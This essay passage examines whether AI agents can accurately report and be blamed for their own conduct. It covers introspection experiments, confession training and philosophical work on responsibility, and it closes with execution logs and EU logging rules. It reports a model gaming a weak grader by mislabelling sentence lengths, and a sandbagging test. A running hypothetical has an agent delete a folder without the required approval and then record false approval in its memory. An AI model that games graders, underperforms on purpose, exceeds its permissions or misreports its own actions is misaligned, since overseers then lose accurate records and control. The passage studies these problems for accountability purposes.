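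Two controls support his interpretation. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the matching pattern had more effect than the pattern for some other word, so the effect wasn't just confusion from any interference. Adding the "bread" pattern later, while the model was reading the question about its intention, didn't have a similar effect, so the pattern's presence when the model answered was not enough. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, though many other Claude models also showed it to some degree.

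Lindsey counts a model's report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends on the internal state it describes. A model could correctly call itself a language model just because it was trained to, without the answer depending on its internal state. In the "bread" experiment, the model's answer did depend on its earlier state, but it was wrong because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention to say it. A model with access to a past state can therefore still report it inaccurately if something has altered that state.

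The intention in this experiment is also just a prediction of the next word, and Lindsey suggests that a narrow mechanism for checking whether a word fits an earlier prediction could explain the result. Such a check is much simpler than remembering why one chose to delete a folder. Lindsey phrased his questions in only a few ways, and normal use doesn't involve altered activations. He stresses that failures of introspection are still the norm. In a related experiment, he planted a concept in Opus 4.1's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Even under the best conditions, it detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time.

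Lindsey asked his question in the same conversation, so the earlier activations were also still available to the model. The agent that answered the accountant was in a new session and had access only to text. Even if it could have consulted its intentions just after deleting the folder, it couldn't do so a week later.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to train models to report their own conduct more accurately. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that could follow an answer with a separate "confession". The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting to a broken rule never lowers the score for the original answer, so a model that cheats can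 keep its reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this should favour honesty even if the scoring is unreliable. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average. A false confession might also have a 50% chance of fooling its grader, but an honest one may be more likely to be accepted, because it is easy to admit to a trick and point to the evidence. If so, an honest confession earns more reward on average than a false one.

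One of the test tasks was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that weren't 12 words long. As training went on, the grader got worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted to nearly all of its failures.

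In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI estimated an average 4.4% chance that the model would break an instruction and then not confess. This is a share of all responses, including those that broke no instruction, so it doesn't measure how likely the model is to confess once it has misbehaved. The model would have failed to confess to 8.8% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of its responses, and to 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

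OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is roughly what we should expect, since rewarding honesty encourages a model to report what it can tell about its behaviour but doesn't give it information it lacks. If the agent in the folder case had to confess after reading the false summary, it could honestly but wrongly report that it had followed the rule. A confession written straight after the deletion would be more likely to be right.

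OpenAI calls this small-scale work a proof of concept. In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared a model before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had done nothing wrong, training made little difference, because the model rarely confessed to things it hadn't done even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state clearly that it had failed to meet an objective, and less likely to say only that it was unsure.

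The trained model appeared to do worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The test included a warning that its developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues found that most of the apparent failures were borderline. In these cases, the model accurately reported that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay below 50%.

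Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer honestly about the rules it is asked to consider but not mention a problem nobody thought to ask about. They don't yet know whether a model confesses more accurately about its own responses than about another model's. When a model confesses to its own response, it can use the internal states that produced it, much as Opus 4.1 used its earlier state in the "bread" experiment. If it is no more accurate about its own responses, it may be working out what it did from the transcript, as any other reader could.

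## Who is responsible when an AI system's record of its behaviour is wrong?

When an AI agent's record of its own behaviour is wrong, the people who designed, configured and supervised its memory are usually responsible. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent could also be to blame. The answer matters to the manager in the folder case. An accountant who believes the false line "Invoices folder deleted after approval" will think she approved the deletion, when she had told the agent to ask first.

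### Can an AI system be blameworthy?

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two broad camps. One thinks a system with a complex enough functional organisation could be a moral agent. The other thinks current systems can't be moral agents, because they lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, is sceptical that AI systems can be responsible, and concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. He argues that a responsible agent can commit itself to a course of action and treat what it does as its own, which requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer that wrongly reads 22°C is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who interpret it, and Keshet thinks a language model's output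 is similar. The model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, and software picks one, often partly at random. In his view, this randomness makes the output vary but doesn't make it a choice.

Keshet's argument is weakest where it infers what models lack from how they work. Keshet describes training as learning to predict the next piece of text, with no sampling, but developers also train models by rewarding outputs the models sampled, as OpenAI did with confessions. That doesn't show that a model's states mean anything to it, but it makes the comparison with a thermometer less obvious. Describing a process statistically also doesn't rule out that it is a kind of reasoning.

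The philosopher Carissa Véliz reaches a similar conclusion by focusing on feeling. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises her argument, a system that feels nothing can't value anything, and a system that values nothing can't act for moral reasons. An agent could follow the manager's rule perfectly without caring whether she lost her invoices.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) defend the opposing view in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. They imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He finds a man lying in a narrow lane at night and drives over him, because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. Travis has nothing against the man, but his indifference is enough to make him blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues argue that some AI systems can show a similar lack of good will.

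Altehenger and colleagues defend an attributionist kind of blame, which means judging the agent negatively and disapproving of what it did, without anger. An agent could be blameworthy in this way without deserving punishment or owing anyone an explanation. They think such blame is still useful because it lets people protest and make clear which norms they stand by. They argue that blaming a blameless target would be unfitting, like laughing at a joke that isn't funny, even though people could protest that way too.

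In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) leaves this question open and thinks we should ask of each system whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat it as an intentional agent. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that the philosopher Frank Martela used ideas from List and Daniel Dennett to examine two agents built on language models. He concluded that they had goals, made genuine choices and controlled their actions.

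But free will of this kind may not be enough for blame. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that List's test doesn't separate acting autonomously from having the free will that responsibility needs. It proposes that this free will requires the capacity to revise one's ultimate ends. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, finds that the argument most defenders of responsibility without consciousness rely on is insufficient as it stands.

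This dispute matters more for the deletion than for the false record. On Keshet's view, the agent isn't blameworthy for either. On Altehenger and colleagues' view, the agent might be to blame for the deletion if it had the manager's rule in its context and gave it no weight. It could be to blame for the false record only if that also showed a lack of good will, which it doesn't if the agent was only filling in what usually happens.

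### The responsibility gap

If the agent isn't to blame, perhaps nobody is. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which no one is responsible. Normally, responsibility falls on whoever has control: the operator when the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer when it doesn't.

Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses and stores each picture with an estimate of how hard it was to cross. When it sees similar ground, it uses the estimate to decide whether to go around. The vehicle then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to drive there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered after it reached Mars. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible. He thinks society must either accept such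 gaps in responsibility or stop using such machines, and he considers the second option unrealistic.

A common reply is that people control the decision to use an unpredictable machine, even if they don't control everything it does. Matthias partly anticipates this. In another of his examples, an elevator that learns from traffic in the building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings, but he distinguishes this from responsibility for the particular failure.

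The manager may care most about who let the agent delete folders without a check, and somebody did decide to allow that. She probably doesn't need to find someone who foresaw that it would delete the invoices folder that afternoon.

Other replies assign responsibility more widely. Altehenger and colleagues would hold some AI systems responsible, though they accept that this does not close a gap in who deserves punishment or who has to explain what happened. They also cite the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who would assign responsibility, regardless of fault, to every human or artificial agent in the network that produced the harm.

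Altehenger and colleagues note that some writers on the responsibility gap are concerned with punishment and others with the obligation to explain. Even if nobody deserves punishment for the false record, the firm can still explain what happened, correct the record and tell the accountant that the manager approved nothing.

The responsibility gap is narrower for records than for actions. Matthias contrasts neural networks, whose knowledge people can judge only from their behaviour, with older systems that store explicit rules people can read and correct. A language-model agent combines the two, because its weights are hard to interpret but its memory is usually text. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the model would write "deleted after approval", but anyone with access could have read the line the next morning and compared it with the log.

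### What would bear the responsibility?

Suppose an AI system could be blameworthy. We would still need to know which thing to blame when the accountant complains a week later.

The weights are the most stable candidate, but the same weights may be running in thousands of other sessions at firms with no connection to these invoices. If the weights tend to produce agents that skip approval, that is a good reason to criticise the model, but it doesn't identify the agent that deleted this folder.

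The session that deleted the folder is a more specific candidate for responsibility, but it ended that afternoon. The session that answers the accountant has the same weights and reads the first session's summary, but it deleted nothing. If each session is a separate agent, the second is more like a new employee who trusts his predecessor's notes.

A persona that continues through a memory store would last from the deletion to the complaint. Chalmers defends a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He thinks people who talk to language models are talking to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies these with virtual entities that belong to conversation-based memory threads, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. His view would have to be extended to cover the folder agent, whose store connects separate sessions rather than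 the messages of one conversation.

A quasi-agent also needn't be a responsible agent. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out experience. If Véliz is right that blame requires feeling, these virtual entities can be blamed only if they have experiences, and a theory of how they persist doesn't establish whether they do.

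Some philosophers doubt that users of AI systems have a lasting conversation partner at all. Jonathan Birch (not the Birch who argues that offenders must remember their crimes) warns that the illusion of one will lead millions of users to think AI systems are conscious. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* discusses Birch but holds that language models can be lasting conversation partners.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) applies Locke's idea that "person" is a forensic term. People need a persistent identity both to deserve blame and to make promises. The paper accepts that a persona can show consistent traits across sessions, but denies that this amounts to the identity that accountability requires. It suggests that identity may be easier to establish for some robots, such as one that cannot be backed up and whose own hardware stores its long-term memory and does all of its thinking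 and no other system's. Such a robot would be much more like Anna than the folder agent is.

### Copying, editing and deleting a memory

The choice of bearer makes a difference once someone changes the memory store after the deletion:

| What someone does to the store | If the weights are the bearer | If the first session is the bearer | If the persona is the bearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it to a second agent | No difference | No difference | Two personas now continue from the one that deleted the folder |
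| Edits the line about approval | No difference | No difference | Probably the same persona, with a different record |
| Deletes the whole store | No difference | No difference, since the session had already ended | The persona ends, unless a copy survives |

Copying an AI persona makes blame hard to assign because we are used to blaming people, who can't be copied. If both resulting personas are fully to blame, an operator can turn one culprit into a thousand by copying a file. If neither is, copying clears the agent of blame. We could blame each for what the original did, but then we could blame one without knowing whether to blame the other.

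Suppose someone adds the line "Payroll folder deleted without approval" to the memory store of an agent that never touched the payroll folder. The agent will confess to something it didn't do, but it is no more guilty than Ruth, who sincerely remembers keeping $700 that she never kept. A persona should therefore be connected to its past by how its memory developed, not by what the memory currently contains. On that view, an agent that did make the deletion is still connected to it, despite the false line about approval.

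If only the persona were responsible, a firm could remove the sole responsible party by deleting the agent's memory store, and nobody would be left to answer the accountant. Firms can have good reasons to delete a store, and Du lists support for deletion requests among the aims of a well-run memory system. But people who could have prevented the error shouldn't escape responsibility by deleting the agent's memory.

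### How far do the arguments about people apply?

Butler observed that remembering or forgetting can't change the past. In the folder case, the agent's delete command removed the invoices, and a later summary can't make it true that the manager deleted them or approved the deletion.

But the comparison with Anna soon fails. She is still the same woman despite her false memory, so her colleague can blame her, but it is unclear whether anything in the AI system lasts long enough to be blamed. Leibniz's point about testimony also applies differently. Anna can tell remembering the afternoon from reading a bank statement, whereas a new session of the agent learns about the past by reading text, whether that text is its own summary or the log. So it has no obvious reason to trust its "own" record over the log, and developers can instruct it to trust the log.

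McDougal's objection about manipulation applies too. If a system's responsibility depended on its record, anyone able to revise the record could reduce that responsibility. An agent could learn to do this without scheming. If a developer rewarded agents for having fewer violations in their own summaries, leaving violations out would earn as much reward as not committing them, and might be easier to learn.

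Anna's case differs in an important way, because she takes the forgetting pill to escape blame for her own act. The operator may have a clearer motive than the agent, since a record of approval shifts blame from his software to the manager. Unlike Anna, who has to change her own memory, he can also edit the record without changing anything about himself. The objection therefore supports restricting what operators can edit at least as strongly as it supports restricting what agents can edit.

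We trace Anna's later failure back to her own earlier choice, but in the folder case we trace the agent's failure back to choices that other people made. This is more like holding an employer responsible for poor supervision. Those people are to blame for their choices, such as leaving the deletion tool unguarded, but not for deleting the folder.

### Who had control over the memory?

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides an agent into the coordinating software, the language model and the tools, which often come from different suppliers. It holds that whoever configures a tool is responsible for the access it allows, and that the coordinating software is responsible for accepting or rejecting what the tools send back. In the folder case, several choices could have contributed:

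- Someone let the deletion tool run without first checking for a recorded approval.
- Someone designed the memory so that later sessions see the summary and not the log.
- Someone gave the model permission to write its own record with no check on it.
- Someone at the firm had access to the log and never looked at it, even after the accountant complained.

The first of these helps explain the deletion, and the other three help explain why the false record misled people. Fixing one problem doesn't necessarily fix the other. If the deletion tool had required proof of approval, the invoices would not have been deleted, but the model could still have written false entries about other work.

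How much control a developer had over the record also depends on who decides what the agent stores. Du distinguishes three arrangements. In the first, developers write fixed rules, such as summarising after a set number of messages. In the second, the model decides when to save or search for something, and how well it does so depends partly on how clearly its instructions describe the memory tools. In the third, training teaches the model when to store, summarise and discard. Developers can usually predict what a fixed rule will do. The third arrangement comes closest to Matthias's responsibility gap because nobody writes the rule, though someone still chose what the training would reward.

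Responsibility also depends on what people knew. Du recommends storing the raw records separately, because repeated summarising loses details. A developer who knows this and keeps only summaries has a poor excuse when a summary is wrong. A small firm that bought the agent after its supplier said the memory was reliable has a better excuse. That excuse gets weaker once the accountant asks about the invoices, just as Anna's did when her colleague complained.

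Perhaps nobody made a blameworthy choice. The model's developer might have tested its summaries carefully on programming tasks. The company that built the agent might have relied on those tests, and the firm might have reasonably assumed that the company checked summaries against logs. The record could still be false even if all three took reasonable care. They would then owe the manager a correction without deserving blame, but they would have less excuse the next time.

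Operators shouldn't simply say that the agent did it. *The Pragmatist Approach* warns that developers and institutions could avoid accountability by pointing to a system's agency. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* argues that language models can't make amends or bear penalties. An agent could perhaps restore the folder and correct its summary, which looks a little like making amends, but only if its operators gave it the access and kept it running. Even if an agent were blameworthy, that wouldn't excuse its operators, since more than one party can be to blame for the same harm.

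It also would not show that agents should make every decision. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler supposes that developers build non-conscious systems that meet all the standard criteria for moral agency. She still argues that we have grounds for reserving some decisions for people, one of which concerns responsibility.

### What can an execution log settle?

An execution log can show that the agent ran a delete command at 15:14 on Tuesday, that the command succeeded, and that no approval reached the agent through any channel the log covers. If the manager might have approved the deletion by telephone, someone has to ask her.

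The log is much less useful for explaining why the agent did it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, review 71 works on tracing what agents do and which information influenced them. They sort the connections in a trace by where they come from:

- **Instrumented** connections come from the surrounding software, which might record that the agent opened a file and then ran a command.
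- **Inferred** connections are later judgments by a person or a model, such as the judgment that the agent deleted the folder because its summary had left out the manager's rule.
- **Declared** connections come from the agent's own statements, such as "I deleted the folder because it was out of date."

Claims about responsibility are inferred, not recorded. Wang and colleagues point out that a log can record that one agent sent another a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it. The connections a system declares itself are the weakest evidence. Even the reasoning a model writes out before it acts is text it produced, not an observation of the computation behind its action, and a model can act on a stored memory without mentioning it.

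To test an inferred explanation, investigators can replay the session with something changed. Suppose, for illustration, that they restart the agent just before the deletion 100 times with its original context and 100 times with the manager's rule restored. If it deletes the folder without asking in 80 of the replays without the rule but only 5 of those with it, the missing rule probably explains most of what happened. If it deletes the folder just as often with the rule, the agent looks more like Travis. A replay requires the same model and a faithful copy of its original situation.

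Wang and colleagues also distinguish what influences an agent from what supports its claims. The false summary led the later session to tell the accountant that the manager had given approval, but it was no evidence that this had happened. A trace linking the summary to the answer would show where the claim came from without making it more credible.

Labels on stored records have a similar limit. Chen and colleagues tried to stop false records from spreading through an agent's memory by marking where records came from. The marks made no difference unless they correlated with the truth. If the agent wrote every line in its store, marking them all "written by the agent" wouldn't help a later session tell which line about the invoices to doubt. A mark showing that someone had checked a line against the log could help.

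The log also has to be trustworthy, and the operator who often holds it may be one of the people at fault. Wang and colleagues distinguish ordinary logs from tamper-evident ones, which reveal later changes. They found no mention of tamper-evidence or similar guarantees in the descriptions of tracing systems they reviewed. They also found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain from sources and memories to actions and answers. They built their collection by following citations from 15 starting works, so better systems may exist outside it. Many of the works they cite on monitoring and runtime controls had not yet been peer reviewed.

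### Logging duties in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name, to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets a similar requirement for organisations that use the systems. Other laws can change the period.

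These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

An agent that tidies a shared drive probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the Act might not require the firm to keep the log that would clear the manager. Even for a high-risk system, keeping logs for six months could be too short if nobody notices a file is missing until the annual audit. These articles also cover only records of events, so a firm could keep a perfect log for the required period while its agent continued to read and repeat a summary that contradicted it.
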